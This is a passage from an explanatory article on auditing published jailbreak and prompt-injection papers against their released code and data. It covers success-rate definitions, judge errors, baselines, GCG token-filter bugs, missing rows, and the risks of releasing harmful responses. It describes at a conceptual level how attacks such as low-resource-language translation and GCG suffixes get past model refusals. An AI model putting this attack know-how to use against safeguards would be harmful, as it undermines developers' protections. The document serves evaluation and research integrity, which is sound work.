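# Checking Published Attacks on Language Models Against Their Released Code and Data

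## What an attack paper claims and what it releases

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developer tried to prevent. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a phishing email, and researchers have published many papers on ways around the refusals. A typical paper describes a method, tests it on a list of harmful requests against several models, and reports the percentage of requests the models complied with. Related papers study instructions hidden in a web page that a model reads while doing a task (indirect prompt injection) or harmful examples slipped into a model's training data (data poisoning). Other researchers use the reported percentages to choose attacks for safety tests and to check whether a defence helps.

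Many authors release artifacts with the paper so that others can check it. These include code, prompts, datasets, logs and sometimes model weights. The artifacts do not always match the paper. The dataset may lack some of the prompts that the paper counts, or the code may change a different part of the input from the one the paper names. The run without the attack may be missing. The authors may have tested a different system from the one their conclusion is about. How much a mismatch matters depends on what the authors claimed, since a fault that makes a reported percentage wrong can leave the evidence for a single successful attack intact.

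### One experiment, from request to percentage

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks on three small models with publicly available weights: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. One very simple jailbreak translates the harmful request into a language with little text online, because the model's refusal training may not carry over to that language.

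The experiment began with 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. Each request is a goal, meaning something the attacker wants the model to do, such as write a letter to somebody's employer containing false accusations. The attack translated each goal into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, producing four altered prompts. The target model responded to each prompt, and translation software put the responses back into English. A judge then decided whether each response counted as a success. A judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model.

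Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, writes this chain in symbols. With the letters slightly changed, an attack A turns a goal q into a prompt p = A(q), the model M returns a response r = M(p), and the judge J looks at q and r together and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate (ASR) follows by counting:

ASR = (goals with at least one success within K tries) ÷ (all goals tested)

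K is the attempt budget, the number of tries allowed per goal. The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading, because the rate counts goals, not attacks. A goal achieved with only one of the four translations adds as much to the ASR as a goal achieved with all four, so a larger K can raise the ASR even if each try is no more likely to succeed.

Nguyen and colleagues scored the responses with several judges. One was keyword matching, which counts any response as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals. The translation attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (50 goals on each of three models) under this rule, or 96.0%, the highest mean rate of the eight attacks. Another judge was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed instructions from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. It assessed whether the response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.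 The attack succeeded in 4 of the 150 cases according to this judge, or 2.7%, the lowest rate of the eight.

The employer letter shows why the two numbers differ. Vicuna's final response to that goal was a single sentence restating the request in English, probably because the model treated the prompt as a translation exercise. The response contains no letter, but keyword matching scored it as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back. As Nguyen and colleagues note, disagreement between two judges does not by itself show which one is wrong, but for these 31 responses a reader can tell by reading them.

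### The threat model and the quantity behind the percentage

A reader needs to know what an ASR estimates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with tools from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence. The paper starts with the threat model, which in computer security describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, and the system under attack. For jailbreaks, it divides the threat model into three parts.

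**The success criterion** is a rule that determines whether any given response to any given request is the undesirable behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues call it an "oracle" because experimenters generally cannot consult it. The closest real equivalent would be an expert ruling on whether a response breaks a company's stated policy. The judge is a substitute for this criterion, often a poor one, but authors want to draw conclusions about the criterion itself.

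**The goal distribution** is the population of harmful requests that the tested requests are supposed to represent. A test set can represent this population poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 requests from a large jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues. Each was written to violate some provider's usage policy, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "Political Activities", Chouldechova's group judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly permitted. A model that answers most of these ten has not necessarily broken the policy most of the time.

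**The conditions** cover the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The usual terms come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An attacker with query access can send prompts to the model. One with resource control can edit documents or web pages that the model will read, and one with training data control can insert or change training examples. An attacker with model control can alter the model's parameters, and so can train it not to refuse. Knowledge varies separately from these capabilities. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker is in between.

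Authors have to state the conditions explicitly because readers can no longer assume them from convention. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research on image classifiers, where an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Researchers who attack language models almost always allow any input.

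The three parts, together with a particular target system, its settings and a rule for combining repeated tries, define the probability that a goal drawn from the distribution ends in real success when the attacker works under those conditions. This probability is the estimand, the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as α. The definition also includes the attack's own settings, because Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) report in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that the ASR of one attack varies substantially with them.

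The three-year survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival in a wider population of patients. A competent researcher would not compare it with a rival drug's two-year rate, which has a different estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues found a very similar mistake in jailbreak research, where a paper compared the success rate of a single response per goal with that of the best of 392 responses.

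Even with a well-defined estimand, the ASR can land some way off. Part of the error is ordinary sampling. If an attack truly works on half of all goals, a test on 50 independently drawn goals will usually return something between 36% and 64%. The rest comes from the judge. For one response per goal, the expected result is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two systems that are equally vulnerable (α = 0.5 for both) and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46. The systems look different only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

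When α is zero, the formula reduces to the false positive rate, so an attack that never works still scores whatever share of its responses the judge wrongly passes. Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses, running five of the judges on the same underlying language model. The best had false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%, so on similar responses it would give an attack that never works a success rate of about 4% to 6%. Others did worse. On the set that excluded outright refusals, humans had labelled as failures more than a third of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge passed.

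### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

The sentence "Our attack breaks model X 90% of the time" contains three claims. The existence claim is that the attack can work at least once. The rate claim is that it works at a stated frequency. The causal claim is that the attack causes the outcome. Each claim needs different evidence, and a fault in the released code or data seldom weakens all three equally.

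One genuine example proves the existence claim, even if the rest of the dataset is flawed. A row is one record in the dataset, usually a prompt with its condition, response and verdict. Suppose the authors lost 400 of their 500 rows and miscounted the rest. If one surviving row shows the named system giving real harmful help in answer to an altered prompt, the system has that weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this kind of result as an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. Rando and colleagues also see value in demonstrating an attack when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can say precisely how harmful the output is.

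For the example to be genuine, the response must meet the success criterion, which the restated employer letter does not, and it must come from the named system under the stated conditions. It should also do more than repeat the prompt. Rando and colleagues describe a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text already contained in the prompt. The output is harmful but reveals no new vulnerability. An example alone also doesn't show whether the model would have answered the plain request just as readily. Read strictly, the existence claim is that this input, sent to this system, can yield this output.

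A claim about an attack's success rate needs much more support. The authors have to define the rate they are estimating, state the attempt budget and settings, and record every goal they tried, including failures. Someone must also have measured the judge's errors on similar responses. If records are lost selectively, the rate can be wrong even when every recorded success is real. For example, if an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 goals and the released file omits 25 of the 40 failures, the rate computed from the file is 80% instead of 60%.

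For the causal claim, the essential evidence is a comparison with the same goals sent without the attack. The success rate in that run is the no-attack baseline. The effect of the attack is the difference:

effect = α with the attack − α without it

with the system, settings, judge and attempt budget held equal. The budget is easy to forget, though asking a model the unaltered request many times can also produce successes. The experiment of Nguyen and colleagues shows how far a rate and an effect can part. One of their attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of characters found by automated search. According to the Qwen3 judge it succeeded on 34% of goals against Vicuna, but Vicuna complied with 24% of the same requests when nobody attacked it. The appended string can take credit for about ten points, or five requests out of 50. Against Llama 2 the same attack scored only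 18%, and there the baseline was zero, so the whole 18 points count as effect. The lower rate goes with the larger effect.

Authors often make the narrower claim that one feature of the altered prompt, such as a persona or an emotional tone, causes the attack's effect. That feature is the perturbation target, the part of the input that the attack is said to change. A no-attack baseline is too weak to test this claim, because language models can react to almost any rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. The 14.9% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender in particular.

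They explain that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment. Swapping "male" for "female" changes both the stated gender and the words, so the experiment doesn't show which change affected the answer. The remedy is to compare the swap with an edit of about the same size that doesn't change the feature of interest. Their study is not about attacks, and the analogy is limited because a jailbreak succeeds only by moving the model from refusal to compliance, while an answer can flip either way. Random rewording may therefore matter less for jailbreaks, and researchers who publish an attack can measure how much less.

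Software security has an even stricter test. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) audited artifacts from papers in which language-model agents reproduce known software flaws, and sorted what an artifact can achieve into four levels: it is available, it runs, it produces a signal of success such as a crash, or that signal is semantically confirmed. A signal is semantically confirmed if it comes from the flaw in question and disappears when the flaw or the hostile input is removed. To test this, Chen ran the exploits against versions of the software in which the developers had fixed the flaw. Of 30 cases with a verdict, 20 still gave the success signal. One script, meant to exploit a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, crashed both the vulnerable and repaired versions because it passed an empty argument to a function, which had nothing to do with the flaw.

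Chen also tried harmless inputs, and the signal still appeared in 7 of those 19 runs. These runs are negative controls, meaning the attack cannot work in them, so any reported success must be false. Jailbreak researchers seldom have a patched model to test against, but they can put harmless requests or known non-answers through the same judge.

### The layers of an artifact

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much computing research, reviews artifacts and awards badges to papers that pass. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artifact as any digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated. A full set of artifacts for a jailbreak experiment has seven layers.

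| Layer | Contents | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source prompts | The harmful requests before any change | Whether the goals fit the stated distribution (rate); how the system answers them unaltered (cause) |
| Altered prompts | The exact inputs that the model received | Whether a reported example works when sent again (existence); which part of the input changed (cause) |
| Attack code | The program that turns source prompts into altered ones | Whether the method as run is the method as described (rate, cause) |
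| Configuration | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings, attempt budget, judge instructions and threshold | Which estimand the ASR belongs to (rate); whether the runs with and without the attack had equal conditions (cause) |
| Responses | Everything the model wrote, failures included | Whether the original verdicts are right (existence, rate, cause) |
| Verdicts | The judge's mark for each response | Which goals the authors counted as successes (rate, cause) |
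| Analysis script | The code that turns verdicts into percentages | How the authors handled repeated tries, errors and dropped rows (rate, cause) |

Some missing data is easier to recreate than the rest. Anyone with the responses and the judge's instructions can produce new verdicts. The attack code can regenerate the altered prompts if it is deterministic or its random seed was recorded. Missing responses are harder to replace when the model was accessible only through a company's interface. Rando and colleagues observe that companies update such models without announcement, so the version that produced the responses may no longer exist.

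Responses are also the layer that authors have the best reason to withhold, because a successful jailbreak produces harmful text that someone could use. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the public artifact collection of JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, held 1,803 responses from five attack methods. Of these, 940 were marked as successful jailbreaks, including phishing instructions and defamatory articles, all in plain text. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), researchers in the field have generally hesitated to publish such material. This hesitation is reasonable, but a reader who has only the verdict for each goal can recount the successes without being able to check whether the judge was right.

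The analysis script contains no dangerous text, but in their review of the literature, Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors often leave the ASR computation out of the released code and frequently define the ASR ambiguously. Without the computation, a reader may be unable to tell whether 80% means that the attack succeeded for 80% of goals on the first try or in at least one of fifty tries. It is usually impossible to correct the figure later unless the authors logged every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their own case study because existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

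### Reproduction and re-implementation

There are two ways to rerun a published attack. In a reproduction, someone runs the authors' artifact to see whether it yields the reported result. In a re-implementation, someone builds the attack from the paper's description, whether or not they have seen the authors' code.

ACM's nearest terms are "reproducibility", when an independent group gets the same result with the authors' artifacts, and "replicability", when it gets the same result with artifacts developed completely independently. ACM swapped the two terms' meanings in 2020 to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so a "Results Replicated" badge from early 2020 or before means what "Results Reproduced" means today.

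In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read jailbreak papers and write working versions of 30 attacks. For 22 of these, the agents could consult the original authors' code, and they used it to settle details that the paper left open. For the other eight, they had only the paper's text. Only those eight could count as replications by ACM's standard, because the agents had seen the original code for the rest.

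Most of the details that papers omit are mundane. Fang and colleagues mention decoding (how the model picks each next word), retries after a failed call, and serialization (how the program packs messages into the text that the model receives). Anyone rebuilding an attack has to guess these details, and a wrong guess can change the result. A reproduction avoids the guessing because the settings come with the code, but it also repeats any mistakes in that code. For example, rerunning the translation experiment with its keyword judge would probably give a figure near 96% again, even though Vicuna would still be restating the requests in English.

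## How often papers and their released code disagree, and why

Several groups have counted disagreements between papers and code in machine learning, and others have counted faults in the repositories and reporting of research on language-model safety. None of these counts gives the share of attack papers whose released code or data differ from the text. They suggest that anyone who closely compares an attack paper with its code should expect to find discrepancies, many of which will have innocent explanations.

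### Counts from machine learning

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) defines a paper-code discrepancy as a conflict between the method a paper describes and the method its code implements, serious enough that the code does not faithfully reproduce what the paper reports. The code may do something different from the text, contain an important component that the text omits, or lack a step that the text describes. The definition excludes ordinary bugs and trivial engineering details. It also excludes a default setting that differs from the paper's, as long as the user can select the paper's value. For example, if an attack paper allows 50 tries per goal and the released program defaults to 10, a reader who runs it unchanged gets a different ASR, but the case would not count as a discrepancy.

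Baumgärtner and Gurevych first looked for discrepancies between papers and their code in GitHub issues, the posts where users report problems with a repository. They gathered 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers, had a small language model pick out 232 that seemed to report a discrepancy, and kept 59 after reading them. They found another 65 cases in 171 reports by researchers who had each tried to reproduce a single paper. Two language models then checked every case against the paper and the code, which left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also had GPT-5 alter the code of 204 other papers, which added 543 synthetic discrepancies.

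The 92 real cases do not show how often papers and their code disagree. An issue exists only if somebody ran the code, noticed the conflict and reported it, so a repository without complaints may have had few careful users.

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) started from papers instead of complaints. Of the 742 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) named "spotlights" in 2026, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. The researchers drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14 because of missing files, heavy computing needs or reliance on closed models. AI agents compared the remaining 36 papers with their code, without running it, and recorded 238 contradictions, an average of 6.6 per paper.

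A disagreement counts as a contradiction only if the code conflicts with an explicit statement in the paper. The agents also listed 44 cases of missing code and 11 of details missing from the paper, but did not count them in the total. Training settings such as the learning rate accounted for 41 contradictions, spread over 26 of the 36 papers, and the quantity that training optimises accounted for another 41. Thirty concerned the evaluation procedure and 21 the metric, the two categories most closely related to how an attack success rate could be wrong.

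Wang and colleagues warn that these findings are not error rates and that no human validated them. The sample excludes papers that needed closed models, so it gives little evidence about attacks on commercial chatbots.

### How many disagreements a machine can find

Checking a paper against several thousand lines of code is slow, so a reader may want a language model to do it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave each paper and its code to 22 language models and asked them to list the discrepancies. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). This figure may overstate their ability, because two language models had already helped decide which cases entered the dataset.

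The models did worst when the code contained something important that the paper left out. A model can check whether the code includes each step the paper describes. Finding an omission from the paper is harder because code is full of details that nobody expects a paper to mention, and the model has to judge which ones should have been reported. An unreported loop that retries a failed jailbreak is one such omission.

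The models' reports were mostly correct. For 20 papers, the researchers checked 224 reports that matched no known case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 94.1% of its reports, GPT-5 in 85.7%, and GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, in 67.0%. Together, the confirmed reports and the known cases came to 129 discrepancies in those 20 papers, excluding minor ones. Each of the three models had found only 41% to 56% of them.

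Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, attribute many of the misses to searching in one direction. In their multi-agent system, some agents extract claims from the paper and look for them in the code, while others start from notable pieces of code and look for them in the paper. The agents then discuss cases in which one of them may have read too much into a vague sentence, and a filter removes trivial details. With GPT-5.4, the system found 74 of the 92 real cases (80.4%), compared with 54 (58.7%) for a single GPT-5.4 agent. The multi-agent system's precision, the share of its scored reports that were correct, was 93.7%. These results are not strictly comparable with the 46.7% from the earlier experiment, because Liu and colleagues used a different model to decide whether a report matched a known case.

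They also ran the system on 20 recent conference papers, where it reported 48 discrepancies, 45 of them valid. That is a little over two per paper, far below the ReproBridge figure. The two groups chose their papers differently and set different thresholds for what counts as a discrepancy, and the system misses a fifth of known cases, so it will undercount. A report from such a tool is a good list of places to look, but an empty report is only weak evidence that a paper and its code agree.

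### Safety and security research

The available counts for research on language-model safety mostly concern whether the code runs and whether the paper identifies what the authors tested. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* covers 31 benchmark papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each paper's code, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Only 39% of the papers had code that ran without modification, and 16% had a flawless installation guide. Both percentages include four papers that had no public repository. Without those four, the share that ran unmodified would be about 44%.

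Repairing released code can create a conflict with the paper even where none existed before. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0, and six of these were not properly prepared for the change. To get the failing code to run, one of the two researchers rewrote the calls to OpenAI's models, while the other left the calls alone and patched the library or wrote adapters around it. Two later papers could therefore report results on the same benchmark after running different code, with no sign of this in either text.

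Many other papers have no accessible code to compare them with. The same study covered 382 papers on these topics that did not introduce benchmarks, and only 44% had an accessible official repository.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Just over half studied the security or safety of language models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding software flaws. Fifteen researchers drew up a list of nine pitfalls, and two of them judged each paper independently before settling their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found or judged likely.

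The most common pitfall by far was failing to identify the model precisely enough for someone else to use the same one. It was fully present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in nine more, and none of the 62 discussed it. A name like "GPT-4" covers several versions, and Evertz and colleagues found that accuracy on one hate-speech task ranged from 77% to 89% across three of them. The survey shows that for most of these papers a reader could not tell from the paper whether a rerun used the right model, but it does not show that the papers disagree with their code.

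### Bugs with a measured effect on attack success

Few studies measure how much an implementation fault changes an attack's success rate. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox of twelve attacks, is one that does. Its developers found faults in earlier implementations while building the toolbox. Several of these faults affected GCG, the attack that appends an automatically found string to the request.

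Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GCG searches directly among tokens, but someone attacking a company's chatbot can send only text. Some token sequences cannot come from any text, because the software that splits text into tokens would merge two neighbouring pieces into one. A prompt built from such a sequence may work in experiments but be impossible to send as text. Earlier programs filtered out these sequences, but they checked the appended string by itself and missed merges where it meets the rest of the conversation.

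AdversariaLLM checked the whole conversation instead. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, its filter rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for an existing filter. The difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs. The old filter could also accept prompts that the attacker had no way of sending, which is a fault in the threat model.

Other faults weakened the attack by misplacing spaces and control markers, which must be in exact positions in a model's input. The search then had to compensate for these formatting errors. Correcting these faults as well raised the attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, dataset and attack algorithm. A paper that used the faulty code would have understated how vulnerable those models were.

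Even without a bug, ordinary choices can change the result substantially. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six configurations a researcher might use in good faith. They varied the chat template (the fixed text a program wraps around each message), the token filter and the numerical precision of the model's weights. They counted a goal as achieved if the prompt at any step of the search succeeded.

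| Chat template | Token filter | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommended | From a widely used GCG program | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommended | Unusual characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

The system message contains standing instructions placed before the conversation. Leaving it out lowered the attack's score by 30 points, more than the gap between many competing attacks. The paper's name for the attack and the model would be the same in all six rows.

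### Why papers and code drift apart

Research code keeps changing after the paper is written. Baumgärtner and Gurevych mention updates and new experiments that were never added to the manuscript, simplifications made for readability, and cases where one person wrote the paper and another wrote the code. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, has a separate category, "version skew", for repositories from a later generation than the paper.

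For one of the 36 papers in Wang and colleagues' study, on a method called HELIX, the current code used a different architecture from the one the paper described. An AI agent that tried to reproduce the result restored the paper's architecture but kept the code's batch size and learning rate. It got an error of 0.153 on one task, outside the range that counted as a match (0.125 to 0.134). Another revision in the repository's history had the paper's architecture and different settings, which gave an error of 0.130. Someone who downloaded only the current files could easily have concluded that the published result was false.

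Default settings cause disagreements because nobody consciously chose them. An author who loads a model with a popular library gets that library's chat template and may not think to report it. According to *AdversariaLLM*, some templates insert the current date into the prompt, so the same script sends a different input on a different day. Generating many responses at once, which saves time, can also change them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard batch routine gave the same response as generating one at a time in only 19% of cases, over 256 tokens and with random sampling turned off. A rerun can therefore produce rows that differ from the released ones even though nobody has altered either set.

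Licences explain some missing files. The data statement of *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) excludes model weights and outside services' outputs that the authors could not redistribute, and refers readers to the original providers. If those providers change or remove their files, readers may be unable to assemble the materials that the authors used. Some safety benchmark authors also release only part of a dataset for copyright or ethical reasons.

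Commercial models can disappear altogether. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of a named model in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of those uses, the model's retirement date came before publication or within two years after it. In a self-audit, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the fifteen models it named were gone by mid-August 2026, although its measurements dated from late May and early June. Code that calls a retired model stops working. Substituting a newer model gets the code running again, but it then no longer matches the paper.

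Retirement is only part of the problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and offered artifacts that initially looked complete. Only five of these were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the published results.

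### The case for withholding prompts and responses

Other gaps are deliberate. Authors may withhold harmful responses and the prompts that produced them, because others could reuse a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals. Authors can't take this material back once it is public. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found eight visible copies of JailbreakBench's public collection of responses on GitHub, and nobody can count the downloads. Only 6% of the 31 benchmark papers had a repository with adequate guidance on ethical use.

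Releasing working code also carries a risk of misuse. Fang and colleagues, whose agents turned jailbreak papers into runnable programs, acknowledge that their system may help people misuse known attacks because it removes much of the engineering work. A reader needs some skill to implement an attack from a written description, but very little to run a finished script. An author who has broken a widely used model therefore has a serious reason to withhold the script, at least until the company behind it has had time to respond.

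The same system also makes withholding code less effective, since its agents rebuilt eight attacks from the papers' text alone. If an attack generates its prompts automatically and the paper explains how, withholding the code mostly just delays people who want to use it. Withholding probably protects more when the prompts are handwritten and the paper describes them only in general terms, but outside researchers are also least likely to be able to recreate those prompts.

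Authors can also release only part of their material. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* was submitted with source code and processed results, organised for checking its tables and figures rather than as a ready-made attack tool. Others could share the raw responses only with reviewers or vetted researchers, or publish a weakened set of attacks. If they publish a weakened set, the public data will differ from the data that produced the result.

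Each of these leaves the public reader with less to check, and a reader who finds a file missing can't tell whether it was withheld for safety or left out through carelessness. Authors can safely remove much of this doubt by stating how many rows they withheld, from which conditions, and why. They have little safety reason to withhold the judge's instructions, the attempt budget or the script that calculates the ASR.

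### Why a contradiction does not show that the result is wrong

Wang and colleagues write a measured result as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the result to expect if someone runs the experiment exactly as specified, D is the shift caused by departing from the specification, and ε is random variation. A contradiction between paper and code is a possible source of D, but reading the two side by side reveals neither its size nor its direction. In one of the 36 papers the stated learning rate was 0.0001, while the released code used 0.001. The contradiction is plain, yet nobody can work out its effect on the results without training the model both ways.

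A contradiction between a paper and its code may have too small an effect to matter. The 238 contradictions involved 669 of the 1,463 published figures that Wang and colleagues selected for checking. Human researchers tried to reproduce every figure five times, following the paper wherever it conflicted with the code. They obtained compatible results for 1,029 figures and failed on the other 434, because the numbers disagreed or they could not complete the runs. Even if all 434 failures were among the 669 figures with a contradiction, the other 235 were reproduced. Some of the alleged contradictions may be mistakes by the agents, and for some figures the range that counted as compatible was wide. Still, rejecting every figure with a contradiction behind it would have excluded many sound ones.

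The published figure may also have come from code or data that the authors did not release in the same form. One paper in the sample tested image classifiers on 10,000 validation images, but the released program silently gave all of them the same class label. An agent that used the code as released got a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. After sorting the images into their proper classes, the agent got 2.288, close to the published figure. The authors had probably sorted the images on their own machine and left that step out of the release.

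In other cases the mistake is in the paper's text. Suppose an attack paper gives a budget of 10 tries per goal, but the code that produced the results allowed 50. The reported attack success rate may be accurate for 50 tries, but the paper's claim about it is false as worded. The successful examples are still genuine. Whether the paper can still claim that the attack caused those successes depends on how many tries the authors allowed when they sent the same goals without the attack.

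Finally, the person or program making the comparison can be mistaken. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's check, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised one of its few false alarms because the software that converted the paper to text had dropped a term from a formula, and another because it recalled a formula from a different paper. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* has a separate category for comparisons that could not be settled by reading the files, and its authors contacted the researchers responsible for every alleged mismatch before publishing the list. An author can often say in one email which version of the code produced the published number. If nobody answers, the remaining test is to run the attack once as the paper describes it and once as the code implements it, with everything else the same.

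## Missing rows and substitute datasets

Released data can conflict with a paper even when the code is correct. The most obvious sign is a mismatched row count, such as a file with 160 prompts when the paper describes 200. How much the 40 missing rows could change the result depends mostly on why they are missing.

### Why rows go missing

Some runs are missing from a dataset because they failed, for example when a call to the model timed out or an agent repeated the same step until the program stopped it. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested how AI agents react when a software tool gives them a broken result, and excluded 84 of 480 runs (17.5%). In 66 of these the agent hit a limit on repeated steps, and in the other 18 it called a tool incorrectly. All 84 runs came from Llama models and none from GPT models. Of the 84, 37 came from a single condition, in which the tool returned an error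 code that the agent did not recognise, and the Llama models tended to keep retrying.

The study treats these loops as a separate kind of failure and argues that they do not distort its comparison between models. That is fair for the runs that finished, but measuring how often a Llama agent mishandles a broken tool also requires the unfinished runs, since getting stuck is one way of mishandling it.

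Faults can also remove whole files. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training models to refuse selectively, includes an audit that found 112 score files missing for one benchmark of harmful requests and 109 for each of two others, but only three isolated gaps elsewhere. Because the losses are so concentrated, they probably have a common cause. The paper reports the affected averages only where all the necessary scores exist.

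Refusals are a harder case, because whether to drop them depends on what the experiment measures. *PentestEval* (2025) tests how well models can carry out the steps of an authorised break-in. Its researchers found 6 refusals in 648 runs, reran those runs and left the refusals out of the scores. This is sensible in a test of skill, but it would badly distort a jailbreak experiment, where a refusal is the most obvious way for the attack to fail. Dropping refusals removes failures from the denominator, and rerunning them gives the attack extra tries at the prompts where it failed.

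*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, instead kept all 860 failed responses among its 36,227 and scored them zero. Safety guardrails caused 47 of the failures, all from one model, while 757 came from another model whose records contained no readable answer. An attack study should treat these two groups differently, because an unreadable record doesn't show whether the attack succeeded. If the guardrail belongs to the system under attack, a blocked response should stay in the data as a failed attack.

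Authors also leave rows out deliberately. Some publish only the successes, which is enough to show that the attack can work but not how often it does. Readers can still calculate the success rate if the authors state how many goals they tested and confirm that the file contains every success, since all the other goals must then be failures.

Other papers remove duplicates. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) pooled the requests from AdvBench and another public list, HarmBench, and deleted exact and near copies, leaving 491 of AdvBench's 520 requests and 385 from HarmBench. This was done before any model was tested on the prompts, so it cannot have depended on the results. It slightly changes what is being estimated, because a request that appeared five times in the original list now counts once. A paper that used all 520 AdvBench requests could therefore correctly report a different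 rate from one that used the 491.

Finally, the release may contain only a sample of the data. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planting false documents in the collections that models search, lists what its release omits. Licences and file sizes prevented redistribution of the full document collections, so the release includes a "toy/representative subset" and scripts for rebuilding the public parts. A toy subset can show that the program runs, while a representative one can also support an estimate of the success rate, but only if the rows were chosen without regard to their outcomes.

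### Random loss and selective loss

In the earlier example of selective loss, omitting 25 failures from 100 rows raised the success rate from 60% to 80%. Random loss distorts the rate far less, even when more rows are missing. If an attack succeeds on 1,200 of 2,000 prompts, also 60%, and a disk fault destroys half of the rows at random, the remaining 1,000 rows will usually give a rate within about two percentage points of 60%.

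The general relation is easiest to write in odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

odds in the release = true odds × (share of successes kept ÷ share of failures kept)

In the earlier example, the true odds are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. The file contains every success but only 15 of the 40 failures, a share of 0.375, so the odds rise to 1.5 ÷ 0.375 = 4, a success rate of 80%. If successes and failures are equally likely to remain in the file, the expected odds stay about right however many rows are missing, although the estimate is noisier when few rows remain.

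A reader rarely knows these two shares. Authors may say that rows were lost to "API errors", but a provider's safety filter can also return an error, and is more likely to when the model was about to write something harmful, so the label doesn't show whether the loss was random. Comparing losses across models, conditions and types of request is a better test, and it revealed the pattern in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*.

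### What the remaining rows can prove

Even without knowing why rows are missing, a reader can work out how far they could move the result. Let n be the number of rows the paper used, m the number in the release, and k the number of successes among those m. There are n − m missing rows. If every one of them was a failure, the total number of successes is k. If every one was a success, it is k + n − m. So

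k/n ≤ full ASR ≤ (k + n − m)/n

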